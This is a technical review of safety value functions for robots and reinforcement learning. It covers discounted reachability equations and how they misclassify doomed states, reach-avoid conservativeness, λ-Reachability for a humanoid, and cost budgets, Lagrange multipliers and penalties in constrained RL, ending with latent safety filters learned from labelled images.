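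Some pairs of margins have the same sign everywhere without either being an increasing function of the other. The humanoid's combined height and tilt margin in two different sets of units is such a pair. These also give the same unsafe set. V(s) is negative exactly when every policy from s meets a state with a negative margin, which means a state in the failure set. That condition mentions the set and nothing else about the margin, so two margins with the same failure set must agree on it. (The argument assumes that some policy achieves the best score and that some moment on its path has the worst margin, as is the case with finitely many states.)

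The same reasoning applies to the reach-avoid problem, whose score also consists of minima and maxima. Applying the same φ to both margins gives φ of the old value. If each margin has a different function applied to it, the new value generally can't be computed from the old value alone, but it has the same sign.

All of this depends on the solution using only comparisons. Practical learners constantly use weighted averages, and applying an increasing function before averaging does not generally give the same result as applying it afterward.

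### What discounting does to a doomed state

Akametalu and colleagues trace the exact equation's false solutions to a missing property. An update is a *contraction* if it always brings any two guesses closer together by at least a fixed factor. A contraction has exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach it from any starting point. The discounted update that Fisac and colleagues proposed in 2019 has this property:

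V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max over u of V(f(s, u)) }

The discounted update can be read as ending the episode immediately with probability 1 − γ, so that only the present margin counts, and otherwise continuing as before. If two guesses differ by at most ε, taking the minimum and maximum cannot widen the gap, and multiplying by γ then shrinks it to at most γε. With γ = 0.99, the error at least halves every 69 rounds.

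The price is visible in a simple chain of states. The system has no useful choices and will fail in exactly k steps. Its margin is M at every step before the failure and −m from then on. In the failed state V = −m. Working backwards from there:

V₁ = (1 − γ)M − γm = M − (M + m)γ

V₂ = (1 − γ)M + γV₁ = M − (M + m)γ²

V_k = M − (M + m)γ^k

The exact value is −m at every step. The discounted value moves from −m towards M as the failure gets further away, and stops being negative once γ^k falls to M/(M + m) or below. From that distance onwards, even a perfectly converged learner wrongly classifies the state as safe. The table shows how many steps before the failure this error begins.

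| Margins | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M = 1, m = 10 | 23 | 239 | 2,397 |
| M = 1, m = 1 | 7 | 69 | 693 |
| M = 10, m = 1 | 1 | 10 | 96 |

The humanoid's controller makes 50 decisions a second, so 69 steps take 1.4 seconds and 10 steps take 0.2 seconds. In the bottom left cell, a system that will fail on the next step has the value 10 − 11 × 0.9 = 0.1.

Only the ratio of M to m matters, so multiplying the whole margin by a constant changes nothing. Making failures deeper helps, but slowly. At γ = 0.99 and M = 1, m must rise from 1 to 1,023 to move the error from 69 steps out to 690. Raising γ to 0.999 has about the same effect, but the error then takes 693 rounds to halve.

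A real margin usually falls as the failure approaches, but the effect survives. For the doomed car at 8 m and 10 m/s, whose margins under full braking are 8, 0.5 and −2 at one-second steps, the discounted equation with γ = 0.8 gives:

| Margin | Exact value | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| Signed distance | −2 | +0.40 |
| Clipped at 2 m | −2 | −0.80 |
| tanh(d/5) | −0.38 | −0.04 |
| Plus or minus one | −1 | −0.28 |
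| One-sided | −2 | −1.28 |

For the signed distance, the last second gives 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.5, and the second before it gives 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.4. The value is positive despite the crash because of the 8 m of clear road at the start. Clipping the margin at 2 m replaces that 8 with a 2, which makes the value negative again. At 50 steps a second, a discount of 0.8 per second corresponds to a light discount of 0.9955 per step.

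### Other ways to discount

If the boundary moves, one remedy is to move the threshold as well. Akametalu and colleagues subtract the cap L from the margin before discounting and add it back afterwards:

V(s) = L + min{ ℓ(s) − L, γ (max over u of V(f(s, u)) − L) }

On the chain, with M = L, this gives the same values as before. Ganai and colleagues point out that the two discounted updates are identical for a yes-or-no cost. Every state with V at or below zero is unsafe, but some unsafe states have V above zero. Akametalu and colleagues prove that a threshold of L(1 − γ^K) includes every unsafe state, where K is an upper bound on the number of steps until the closest approach. With L = 1, γ = 0.99 and K = 69, a filter would have to act in every state with a value up to 0.50, including many safe ones. They tested the bounds on a system with a position and a speed that has to stay inside a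 box, using two discount rates and an upper bound of two seconds on the time to the closest approach. The thresholds come to 0.18L and 0.33L, and the milder discount gave the tighter approximation. The designer has to know K, which may be hard for a system whose failures develop slowly.

The one-sided margin avoids the error altogether. With M = 0 the chain formula becomes V_k = −mγ^k, which is negative for every k. El-Hajj and colleagues get the same result for margins of any shape by discounting the margin itself, so that the score of a future is the minimum of γ^t ℓ(s_t). Multiplying by a positive number cannot change a sign, so every future that contains a failure still scores below zero. The corresponding update,

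V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), γ max over u of V(f(s, u)) },

is also a contraction. They prove that its only solution has exactly the right unsafe set.

Akametalu and colleagues had considered this version in 2018 and rejected it. Multiplying a positive margin by γ^t makes it smaller, so the minimum tends to fall on distant margins, even though discounting is supposed to make distant events matter less. Over an endless future, γ^t ℓ(s_t) shrinks towards zero along every safe path with a bounded margin, so all safe states have the value zero. A car that will stop a hand's breadth from the wall then has the same value as one parked a mile away. An unsafe state whose failure is 690 steps away has the value −m/1,000 at γ = 0.99. The set is exactly right, but identifying it depends on distinguishing zero from values barely below zero. El-Hajj and colleagues nevertheless found that, for a car with three state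 variables, the zero line of their trained network matched a conventional solver's well.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a different yes-or-no quantity. A state's value is the expectation of β^k, where β is the discount factor and k is the step at which the system first reaches a base set without having broken a constraint. Trajectories that never do so contribute zero. Since β^k is positive for any k, the same states have positive value with or without the discount.

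Another option is to fix the number of steps in advance. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) works backwards from a final time and needs no discount to converge, though it allows one to encourage reaching a target earlier. Without the discount, the invariance proof applies in full. But a state that fails one step after the final time counts as safe.

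### Why reach-avoid errs on the cautious side

Hsu and colleagues discount the reach-avoid equation in the same spirit. If the episode ended now, the system would succeed only if it were already in the target and not in the failure set, so the score for stopping is min{ℓ, g}. Their equation is

V(s) = (1 − γ) min{ ℓ(s), g(s) } + γ min{ ℓ(s), max{ g(s), max over u of V(f(s, u)) } }

The second of the two terms being averaged is always at least as large as the first, because continuing includes the option of counting the target as reached now. Giving more weight to the first term therefore lowers the value or leaves it unchanged. In the avoid-only equation, the first term is ℓ(s) and the second is a minimum that includes ℓ(s), so the second is at most as large as the first, and giving more weight to the first raises the value or leaves it unchanged.

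This difference underlies Hsu and colleagues' conservativeness theorem. For any discount factor γ below 1, the system can reach the target without failing first from every state with a non-negative discounted value. Raising γ can add states to this set but never removes any. As γ approaches 1, the set approaches the true one, in the sense that every point of the true set eventually has points of the discounted set arbitrarily close to it. This convergence requires that the true set have an interior and that V not be constant over any stretch of its zero level. A margin that is exactly zero over a band of states, like the distance component of the humanoid's margin, can violate the second condition.

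The margins still decide how cautious the result is. Suppose the target is k steps away, nothing dangerous lies in between, and the target margin is −b on the way and a on arrival. The same calculation as before gives

V_k = −b + (a + b)γ^k

At γ = 0.99, the value is positive only within 68 steps of the target when a = b = 1, within 9 steps when a = 1 and b = 10, and within 238 steps when a = 10 and b = 1. Using the signed distance to a small target in a large room makes a small and b large, so the learner will classify most of the room as unable to reach the target.

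A designer can sometimes turn an avoid problem into a reach-avoid problem, which changes the direction of the error. If the car can halt without touching the wall, it can avoid the wall for good, because a halted car stays safe. "Halted" can therefore serve as the target. If a system might not stay safe after reaching its target, the designer needs something like the reach-always-avoid problem that Sharpless and colleagues solve, because the reach-avoid value doesn't cover what happens after arrival.

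### Averages over chance

When the next state is partly random, learners commonly use its average value, as in Rao and colleagues' form of the discounted equation. Suppose one way of braking always leaves the car 0.5 m from the wall, while another leaves it 3 m away nine times in ten and 2 m past the wall's surface the tenth time. The average signed distances are 0.5 m and 2.5 m, so a learner using them chooses the second. With the plus-or-minus-one margin, the averages are 1 and 0.8, so it chooses the first.

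The sign also loses its plain meaning. Let p be the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve from a state, and let the margin again be M before failure and −m from then on. Without discounting, the equation gives

V = M − (M + m)p

This is the chain formula with p in place of γ^k. The two match because, if an episode continues with probability γ at each step, γ^k is the probability that it lasts long enough for the failure to happen. With M = m, a state counts as safe unless its probability of failure exceeds 50%. With M = 10 and m = 1, it counts as safe up to a failure probability of 91%. To put the boundary at 1%, the designer has to set m = 99M, much like tuning a penalty in ordinary reinforcement learning.

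If the signal is 1 for failure and 0 otherwise, the value is the probability of failure, with no threshold built into its units. Ganai and colleagues explain that the one-step equation remains valid because the signal has only two values. If the present signal is 1, no later signal can exceed it, and if it is 0, the maximum depends only on later signals. The equation can fail for a graded margin. Suppose the present margin is 1 and the next state's value is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The expected minimum is 0.5, but the equation takes the average first and gives min{1, 1} = 1. Ganai and colleagues conclude that the failure probability is of little use for constraints that must never be broken, since most states carry some chance of failure.

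### Networks in place of tables

A neural network's estimate of V is always slightly wrong, and how far a given error moves the boundary depends on the margin's slope at zero relative to its overall range. Suppose a network's error is 1% of the range, and the states run from 2 m past the wall to 40 m in front of it. With the signed distance, the error is 0.42, which moves the boundary by 42 cm. With the distance clipped at 2 m, the boundary moves by 4 cm, and with tanh(d/5) by about 7 cm. For El-Hajj and colleagues' disc, whose margin rises by only 0.1 per metre at the edge, it moves by 10 cm. An error of 0.03 could make that disc vanish, since its lowest margin is −0.025. A margin that jumps from −1 to +1 has no usable slope at zero, and where a smooth network puts the crossing depends on the training data. Margins from a saturated classifier have the same problem, and bounding their slope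 is one response.

Convergence is no longer certain either. El-Hajj and colleagues caution that an update can be a contraction on its own but not when combined with fitting a network, and they leave the question open. Hsu and colleagues' theorem likewise covers exact values, and its guarantee of conservative predictions did not carry over to their networks. The rate at which the network predicted success and its own policy then failed was 6.6% and 7.9% for two versions of a simulated car, 20% for the lunar lander, and 23.3% for the attacker and defender. These figures compare the network's predictions with what its policy did, so some of the failures may come from states where a better policy would have succeeded.

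They fix this by using the network only to choose actions and simulating the policy forward from the state in question. If the simulator is accurate, this guarantees no false successes. They also had to raise γ gradually. Starting at 0.99 made training extremely slow and produced poor values, so on several problems they started at 0.8 and halved the gap between γ and 1 after every 5% of training.

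### Separating convergence from accuracy

That schedule is a compromise, because a low γ makes the updates converge quickly but a high γ is needed for the correct answer. *λ-Reachability*, the method for which Chen and colleagues designed their humanoid margin, controls speed and correctness with separate parameters. It learns the value of a fixed policy, which is the smallest margin the humanoid will reach if it keeps walking the same way, and doesn't look for the safest action.

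For each training example, the method draws a random number of steps n, with probability (1 − λ)λ^(n−1). The average draw is 1/(1 − λ), or 100 steps at λ = 0.99. It then looks up the margins that the robot actually recorded over those steps and sets the target to

min{ ℓ(s_t), ℓ(s_{t+1}), …, ℓ(s_{t+n−1}), b }

With probability δ^n, b is the learner's own estimate of V at the state n steps ahead. Otherwise b is a number too large to affect the minimum. The update is a contraction for any λ whenever δ is below 1. It recovers the exact value as λ approaches 1, even if δ stays fixed.

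The shrinking factor is the average of δ^n, which equals (1 − λ)δ/(1 − λδ). With both parameters at 0.99 this is just under 0.5, so one round achieves the same shrinkage as 69 rounds of the ordinary discounted update. On the chain, the value is M − (M + m)q, where q = 0.99^k (1 + 0.01k). With M = m, the false-safe error now begins 167 steps before the failure, compared with 69 for γ = 0.99. With M = 10 and m = 1, it begins at 50 steps, compared with 10. Raising λ to 0.999 with δ unchanged moves the start of the error in the M = m case from 167 steps to 798. Some error always remains, and Chen and colleagues' proof implies that for λ below 1 the value can be too optimistic but never too pessimistic.

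Some of their practical choices also favor marking states as safe. They initialize the network to mark every state as safe, because the minimum can otherwise make a false alarm self-sustaining. They also train two networks and take b from whichever predicts less danger. They call both choices conservative, which describes the learning but not the robot's behavior.

The simulated robot has 37 joints, and the networks receive between 123 and 310 inputs. Chen and colleagues compared their method with the one-step discounted update, with γ rising from 0.9 to 0.99, and with a network fitted directly to the worst margin later in each recording. They regard the fitted network as an ideal that is rarely available, since it needs complete recordings. The table gives each method's false-safe rate, the percentage it rated as safe among states that led to a recorded failure.

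| Method | Flat ground, simulated | Rough ground, simulated | Thrown balls, simulated | Pushes, real robot | Thrown balls, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.99 | 0.2 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 20.3 | 30.5 |
| λ = 0.5 | 31.9 | 45.5 | 48.0 | 18.8 | 48.4 |
| λ = 0 | 47.4 | 60.2 | 59.6 | 31.8 | 54.0 |
| One-step discounted | 49.3 | 59.7 | 60.5 | 45.2 | 72.2 |
| Fitted to full recordings | 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 19.9 | 23.2 |

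The warnings also came much earlier. On flat ground in simulation, the value for λ = 0.99 turned negative when 99.98% of the time before the failure remained, compared with 22% for the one-step update. Lowering δ to 0.5 raised the false-safe rate there from 0.2% to 17.5%, so δ has some effect on accuracy when λ is below 1.

Chen and colleagues attribute the one-step update's poor results to the slow spread of information, since information about a fall moves back only one step per update and training in simulation lasted 2,000 updates. The discount may also be partly responsible. With λ = 0 and δ = 0.99, their method gives exactly the same values on the chain as γ = 0.99, and almost the same results in simulation. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the error would remain if the one-step learner were trained for long enough.

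The comparison on the real robot is less even because the loss function for λ-Reachability included a term that directly rewards getting the sign right, and the one-step baseline's did not. The ranking of λ also changes for pushes, where λ = 0.5 did slightly better than 0.99 even though it looks only two steps ahead on average. Chen and colleagues suspect that noisy joint readings make distant predictions from simulation unreliable, whereas the motion-capture system tracked the balls smoothly and long horizons still helped. They suggest choosing λ so that the average horizon, 1/(1 − λ), matches the time a failure usually takes to develop.

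## Costs, budgets and penalties in constrained reinforcement learning

Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms maximise a sum, so learning a minimum over time requires a different update rule. Most work on safe reinforcement learning keeps the sum. The designer can assign a cost to each bad step and set a budget for the expected total, subtract a fixed penalty from the reward when the system fails, or limit the probability of failure. These approaches all need a failure set, but not a measure of how far away failure is.

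### What a budget of 25 permits

The usual conventions come from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards. The layout of its 18 benchmark environments changes every episode so that a robot can't memorise a route (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). In the common set-up, a step that breaks a rule has a cost of 1 and any other step has a cost of 0, an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the budget is 25. *ROSARL* (2023) takes that budget from Ray and colleagues. In the benchmark *CRAX* (2026), a policy still counts as safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25.

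A budget of 25 lets the robot spend 2.5% of its time in hazards. Because the limit applies to an average over episodes, very different robots can meet it:

| Steps in hazards | Average cost | Episodes above 25 | Average of worst 10% | Average of worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 in every episode | 25 | none | 25 | 25 |
| 250 in one episode of ten | 25 | 10% | 250 | 250 |
| 1,000 in one episode of forty | 25 | 2.5% | 250 | 1,000 |

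Ray and colleagues mention two stricter kinds of limit. A chance constraint limits how often an episode's total may exceed a given figure, and a constraint on the conditional value at risk limits the average over the worst episodes. The two can rank the same robots differently. A rule that at most 5% of episodes may exceed 25 rejects the robot in the second row and accepts the one in the third, which sometimes spends an entire episode in a hazard. A limit on the average of the worst 1% of episodes ranks the robot in the second row higher.

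Even the first row covers several kinds of behaviour, since 25 steps could be 25 separate one-step incursions or one 25-step stay. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object that an expected total treats rare severe events like frequent mild ones. They propose also measuring the longest unbroken run of costly steps, which would be 1 in the first case and 25 in the second.

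An episode's cost also depends on how the costs of its steps are combined. Ray and colleagues allow a plain total, a discounted total, or an average per step. With γ = 0.99, a robot that is in a hazard on every fourth step of a 1,000-step episode has a discounted total of about 25, but a plain total of 250.

Learners tend to use up the budget, because the shortest route often runs through a hazard. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) reports results for two methods on four Safety Gym tasks, and all eight average costs lie between 22.7 and 26.0. On one of these tasks, the two methods finished at 24.6 and 25.6, but their costs over all of training were 17.7 and 25.1 per 1,000 steps. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting this training cost separately, because a robot that learns in the real world also does damage during training.

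### What a cost of one per step leaves out

A cost of 1 per step of violation measures how long the robot breaks the rule, but not how badly. A robot with one wheel over the edge of a hazard incurs the same cost as one parked in the middle, and a step spent pressing against a cupboard incurs the same cost as a step spent pressing against a child. Separate costs with separate budgets can distinguish contact with the cupboard from contact with the child, but only if the designer anticipated both.

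Permanent damage is harder to encode as a cost. Suppose the robot breaks a vase. If the cost is 1 only at the moment of breaking, a budget of 25 allows 25 broken vases per episode. If a flag keeps the cost at 1 from then on, a vase broken at step 100 of a 1,000-step episode costs about 900 and one broken at step 990 costs about 10, though the damage is the same. If the failure ends the episode, no episode can cost more than 1, so the robot can fail every time and remain far below its budget.

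A graded cost can at least measure how far a system is into the unsafe region. In a pendulum task in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, the cost is zero outside an unsafe range of angles, and inside it equals the angle between the pendulum and the edge of the range. This is the one-sided margin with its sign reversed. Because the cost falls as the pendulum approaches the edge, the learner can use it to find the way out of the unsafe range, which it couldn't do with a constant cost of 1.

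The drawback of that slope is that it lets depth be traded against time. For the car and the wall, with depth in metres, a budget of 25 permits 1 m of penetration for 25 steps or 2.5 cm for all 1,000. A designer might accept one of these and not the other. Squaring the depth leaves the first total at 25 and reduces the second to about 0.6, so shallow violations use very little of the budget. Changing the units from metres to centimetres without changing the budget makes the linear version a hundred times stricter.

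### How a multiplier enforces the budget

To enforce a budget, the learner usually trains two value estimates, one for future reward and one for future cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls them the reward critic and the cost critic. The learner then maximises reward minus λ times cost, where λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a price per unit of cost. (It has nothing to do with the λ of λ-Reachability.) After each batch of episodes with average cost C, the price changes according to the rule in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation of a software library:

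λ ← max{ 0, λ + η(C − B) }

Here B is the budget and η is a learning rate. The Lagrange multiplier on cost rises while the learner is over budget and falls while it is under. *Lagrangian Methods*, from another library, SafePO, gives defaults of B = 25, η = 0.035 and a starting multiplier of 0.001. With a multiplier that small, the learner practically ignores cost at first.

The Lagrange multiplier update reacts late. Suppose the budget is 25 and the average cost in four successive batches is 50, 40, 30 and 20. With η = 0.035, the multiplier goes from near zero to about 0.88, 1.40, 1.58 and 1.40. It is still rising in the third batch, when the cost is close to the budget. In the fourth, the cost is below the budget, but the multiplier is as high as it was at a cost of 40. The policy therefore becomes too cautious, the multiplier drifts down, and the violations return. *Responsive Safety in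 Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) identifies the update as integral control, which responds to accumulated past error. To damp the swings, it adds terms for the current error and its trend, as in an industrial controller.

Better cost estimates would not remove the problem. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that for a fixed policy the multiplier minimises λ(B − C), which is a straight line in λ. The exact solution is therefore zero whenever the cost C is under the budget B and the largest permitted value whenever it is over. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that when a network learns a separate multiplier for each state, its generalisation from one state to another amplifies the oscillations.

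The Lagrange multiplier also needs tuning. According to OmniSafe, a high initial value or learning rate for the multiplier can leave the agent with little reward, while a low one can let it violate the constraint. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) examined eight tasks and found the results highly sensitive to the multiplier. A given cost limit also varied in how restrictive it was, even within one task.

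*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) corrects a policy according to how steeply its cost changes with its parameters. If the cost C exceeds the budget B, and changes at a rate G as the parameters change, the nearest policy that meets the budget is roughly (C − B)/G away. This is a signed distance between policies instead of between states. During a violation, the method adds α(C − B)/G² to the multiplier, where α sets how much of the excess to remove at once. The correction is smaller when the cost is steeper, to avoid overshooting.

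Belouadah and colleagues compared 12 methods on nine tasks, all with a budget of 25. Their method finished within budget on every task, while the ordinary multiplier method exceeded it on four, by 0.5 to 5.5 units. Their method did not always earn the most reward. On one running task it scored 2,008, while another method that also met the budget scored 2,871. It also needs tuning, with α set to 0.85 for the running tasks and 0.3 for navigation. They warn that the estimate of G can be noisy when costs are sparse or discontinuous, as with a cost of 1 per step.

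The cost critic can also be biased. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower of the two estimates is 8 three times in four, so its average is 9. A learner that picks the action with the lower estimate will therefore tend to underestimate its cost. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared critics' estimates with the average true cost over 1,000 episodes and found that two different kinds of method consistently underestimated it. They correct the bias by adding an extra cost for states that resemble remembered violations.

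As a check, Gao and colleagues replaced this extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. All three constants reduced reward, and 5 led to more violations than 3. A constant raises the estimates for dangerous and harmless states alike, so it doesn't help the learner tell them apart. The result suggests that a larger cost is not necessarily safer, though they tested a constant added to a critic's estimate, not a larger cost for failure itself.

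### When a fixed penalty is enough

Many designers skip the budget and subtract a fixed penalty p from the reward when the system fails. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the dynamics are deterministic, that values are exact, and that every state in the unsafe set leads to failure within some fixed time T, whatever the controller does. It proves that under these conditions there is a finite penalty p* such that any p above p* gives a policy that never fails when started in the safe set and earns as much reward as any policy that never fails can.

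The proof compares the most attractive doomed state with the least attractive safe one. Let R be the highest reward per step in the unsafe set. A doomed system can collect at most R on each of T + 1 steps and then pays the penalty, which discounting has shrunk by a factor of γ^T. Let W be the lowest value of any safe state under the best policy that never fails. Let D be the highest reward for a step that leads into or lies in the unsafe set, minus the lowest reward for a step that stays in the safe set. A sufficient penalty is then

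p* = [ R(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + D/γ − W ] / γ^T

The bracket adds up what the agent could gain by failing, and dividing by γ^T compensates for the delay before the penalty arrives. The table shows how quickly 1/γ^T grows. Its last column gives p* for T = 60 when R = 1, D = 1 and W = 0.

| γ | 1/γ^T for T = 10 | for T = 60 | for T = 200 | p* for T = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 7.5 | 86 |
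| 0.95 | 1.7 | 22 | 28,500 | 438 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 556 | 1.4 billion | 6,174 |

The humanoid makes 50 decisions per second, so 60 steps last 1.2 seconds. The factor γ^(−60) is about 22 at γ = 0.95 and 556 at γ = 0.9, so a learner that discounts heavily needs a very large penalty even for a failure that close. T is the longest possible delay, not the typical one. If a controller can postpone an unavoidable failure, a larger penalty is needed to deter it.

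Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. The reward perversely favours falling, with −1 per unit of time on the shelf, 0 at its far end, and +1 while falling off. With their settings, a fall lasting one unit of time requires a penalty of about 4.4, and one lasting five units would require about 295. Discounting future rewards less doesn't always help. It gives the crash more weight, but it also gives more weight to the negative rewards along the shelf, which can make jumping off more attractive. They advise penalising the earlier of two linked events, which here is leaving the shelf rather than hitting the floor. For a car, this would mean penalising the moment when it can no longer stop, but that requires knowing the unsafe set.

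The required penalty also depends on the task reward. The second example is a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. If the only reward is for resting at the right height, any positive penalty is enough. If the reward is 1 for being near that height at any speed, the satellite can collect it on the way to a crash, and the penalty has to be 111. If the reward instead penalizes high speeds, including safe ones, the penalty has to be 136. In that last case, the value that separates safe from unsafe states is about −4.5 rather than zero, because safe states can also have negative values. With no task reward, any positive penalty works and the dividing value is zero.

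Few designers know T and W in advance. Ray and colleagues object to penalties because the right one for a given safety requirement isn't known before training. A penalty that is too small leads to unsafe behaviour, and one that is too large may stop the agent from learning anything. Massiani and colleagues also recommend using the smallest sufficient penalty in practice, since very large ones can hamper exploration and make the problem harder to solve numerically. They leave open whether a finite penalty suffices when a neural network approximates the values. *ROSARL* presents a method that learns a penalty during training, and it counts every episode in which the agent touches a hazard as a failure. On an original Safety Gym task, this method was safer during training than rival methods with a budget of 25, but it struggled to earn reward while avoiding hazards.

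An alternative is to scale the reward. *Safety Modulation* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) adds the cost so far in the episode to the predicted future cost and multiplies the reward by a weight that depends on the total. In its example with a budget of 25, the weight is above 0.99 at a total of 20, 0.67 at 24, zero at 25 and −2 at 26. Because the total includes costs already incurred in the episode, nine episodes without violations can't offset one with 250. But the scheme relies on positive rewards, since a negative weight turns a negative reward into a bonus.

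### Limits on the probability of failure

No fixed penalty can express a requirement such as "fail at most one time in ten". Massiani and colleagues show this with a system that has two actions. One is safe and earns nothing, while the other earns 1 and then leads to failure. With their discount factor of 0.1, always failing is the best policy when the penalty is below 10, and never failing is best when it is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions scores the same, including the desired one. A multiplier that moves back and forth across 10 would make the learner alternate between always failing and never failing.

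A budget can directly limit the probability of failure. If a failure costs 1 and ends the episode, the expected undiscounted cost equals that probability, so a budget of 0.1 allows one in ten episodes to fail. The task may also need a minimum probability of success, since a robot can avoid collisions and still not reach its goal.

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, require the probability of reaching the target without failing first to be at least a chosen figure, and then minimise a cost such as battery use. They use margins to estimate the probability. With the signs used here, ℓ is −M in the failure set and M elsewhere, and g is M in the target set and negative elsewhere. For a given policy, the value satisfies

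V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max{ g(s), γ × (average V of the next state) } }

Wherever V is positive, the probability of success is provably at least V/M. This bound can be far below the true probability. If a state leads to the target with probability 0.9 and to failure with probability 0.1 on the next step, the average next value is 0.8M. At γ = 0.99, the bound is then only 79%.

The bound weakens further as the number of steps to the target grows, because discounting shrinks the value of success just as it shrank the penalty. A policy that always succeeds after 60 steps has V = γ^60 M, which certifies a success probability of only 55% at γ = 0.99 and 5% at γ = 0.95. Pan and colleagues compensate by dividing by the average of γ^T over successful trajectories, where T is the number of steps to the target. This removes most of the excess caution, but it relies on an approximation, so the corrected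 figure is no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

### The same task as a sum and as a minimum

Hsu and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2021 on the particle that has to reach a target box without touching three obstacles. The summing learner received a reward of 1 for a step into the target and a penalty of 0.1 or 1 for a step into the failure set. The reach-avoid learner used the two margins. Each success rate came from 50 training runs, tested from 1,281 starting points.

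With a penalty of 1, the summing learner found a decent set of successful starting points, though its routes often passed close to obstacles. It did not find such a set with a penalty of 0.1. The reach-avoid learner ended with a higher success rate than the summing learner with a penalty of 1, and it learned much faster than the summing learner with a penalty of 0.1. It also kept its distance from obstacles, because the margin reflects near misses.

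A short calculation shows why the smaller penalty fails. Episodes in this test continued after a collision, until the particle reached the outer boundary. At γ = 0.95, one step in the target outweighs one step in an obstacle at a penalty of 0.1 if the target step comes no more than 44 steps later. The learner therefore benefits from passing through a thin obstacle to reach the target. A thick obstacle incurs a larger total penalty because it takes longer to cross, even though the designer presumably objects to both collisions equally. Researchers have applied similar break-even calculations to published rewards for self-driving cars.

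With a penalty of 1, the particle gains nothing by trading one step in an obstacle for one step in the target, but the reward for several steps in the target can still outweigh the penalty for one in an obstacle. Ending the episode at the first collision prevents that. Even then, in the harder version with two thin obstacles, the particle crashed when it started in the central region. Hsu and colleagues suspect that the value changes so abruptly at the top edge of the obstacles that the reward for reaching the target doesn't spread easily to the region below them.

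The comparison favours the reach-avoid learner in one respect, its discount factor, which was 0.9999 against 0.95 for the summing learner. An event 60 steps away kept 99% of its weight for the reach-avoid learner and 5% for the summing learner. The summing learner also had no graded cost or multiplier. The experiment did not test budgets, but it is good evidence that a sparse fixed penalty needs careful tuning, even on a problem with two state variables.

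### Where a sum is the better choice

In some systems, failure is always possible. If a gust of wind can always bring down a drone, a worst-case safety value is negative in every state, and a filter based on it has no safe action to choose. Massiani and colleagues recommend limits on risk for such systems and expect penalties to make performance worse. A budget still distinguishes a drone that crashes once in a thousand flights from one that crashes once in ten.

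Other harms, such as noise, radiation doses, wear on a joint and small scratches on a warehouse shelf, matter mainly through their total, which a minimum over time doesn't capture. Some violation is acceptable here in exchange for enough reward, and the multiplier λ measures that trade-off. When training has settled at the best policy within the budget, λ is roughly the reward gained by allowing one more unit of cost.

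Sums and minima can also work together. So, Ge and Fan (2024), in *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks such as flying a drone to a destination safely on as little energy as possible. If a designer treats the energy as a cost with a fixed budget, too small a budget makes the task impossible and too large a one makes the learner ignore energy. They instead put the remaining budget z into the state, along with a flag y that is −1 until the system fails and 1 afterwards. With the signs used here, the new target margin is

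min{ g(s), −Ky, z }

where K is a positive constant. It is positive only if the system has reached the target, has never failed and has budget left. The method then searches for the smallest starting budget from which success is possible. In simulation, it reached the target about as often as the best existing methods, at up to 57% lower cost. So and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics, however, and the margin again compares quantities in different units.

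Ray and colleagues make a broader case for keeping costs separate from rewards. A reward for assembling one product may be useless for another, but a cost for hitting a person applies whatever the robot is building. Critics reply that this only moves the problem, because a designer who can write the wrong reward can also write the wrong cost. Ray and colleagues accept that a cost function still needs specifying, but answer that methods for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. Later work has used such methods to learn costs for harmful text.

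## Training a margin from labelled failures

People can often recognise a failure that they can't write as a formula. A photograph is enough to show that sweets have spilled onto a table, but a formula for the spill would need the position of every sweet, and cameras can't see the sweets while they are in the bag. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* lists other failures that can't be expressed as a distance, such as toppling an object indirectly, destabilising a stack, or placing something heavy on a fragile surface.

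Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy trained a network to produce the failure margin for the bag of Skittles described earlier, using images that a person had labelled as failures or non-failures. They then learned a safety value from that margin inside a *world model*, a network that compresses observations into an internal (latent) state z and predicts how actions change it. They call this a *latent safety filter*.

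### From recordings to a safety value

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy started by collecting 1,300 recordings of the robot, using one camera on its wrist and another facing the scene. In 1,000 recordings the arm moved at random, in 150 it picked up the bag without spilling anything, and in 150 it spilled. The filter can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict, and the model has to be trained on some spills to predict them.

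The next step is to train the world model. An existing image network, DINOv2, divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. A second network learns to predict those numbers for the next frame from the last three frames, the arm's pose and its actions. Neither network needs labels showing where the sweets are.

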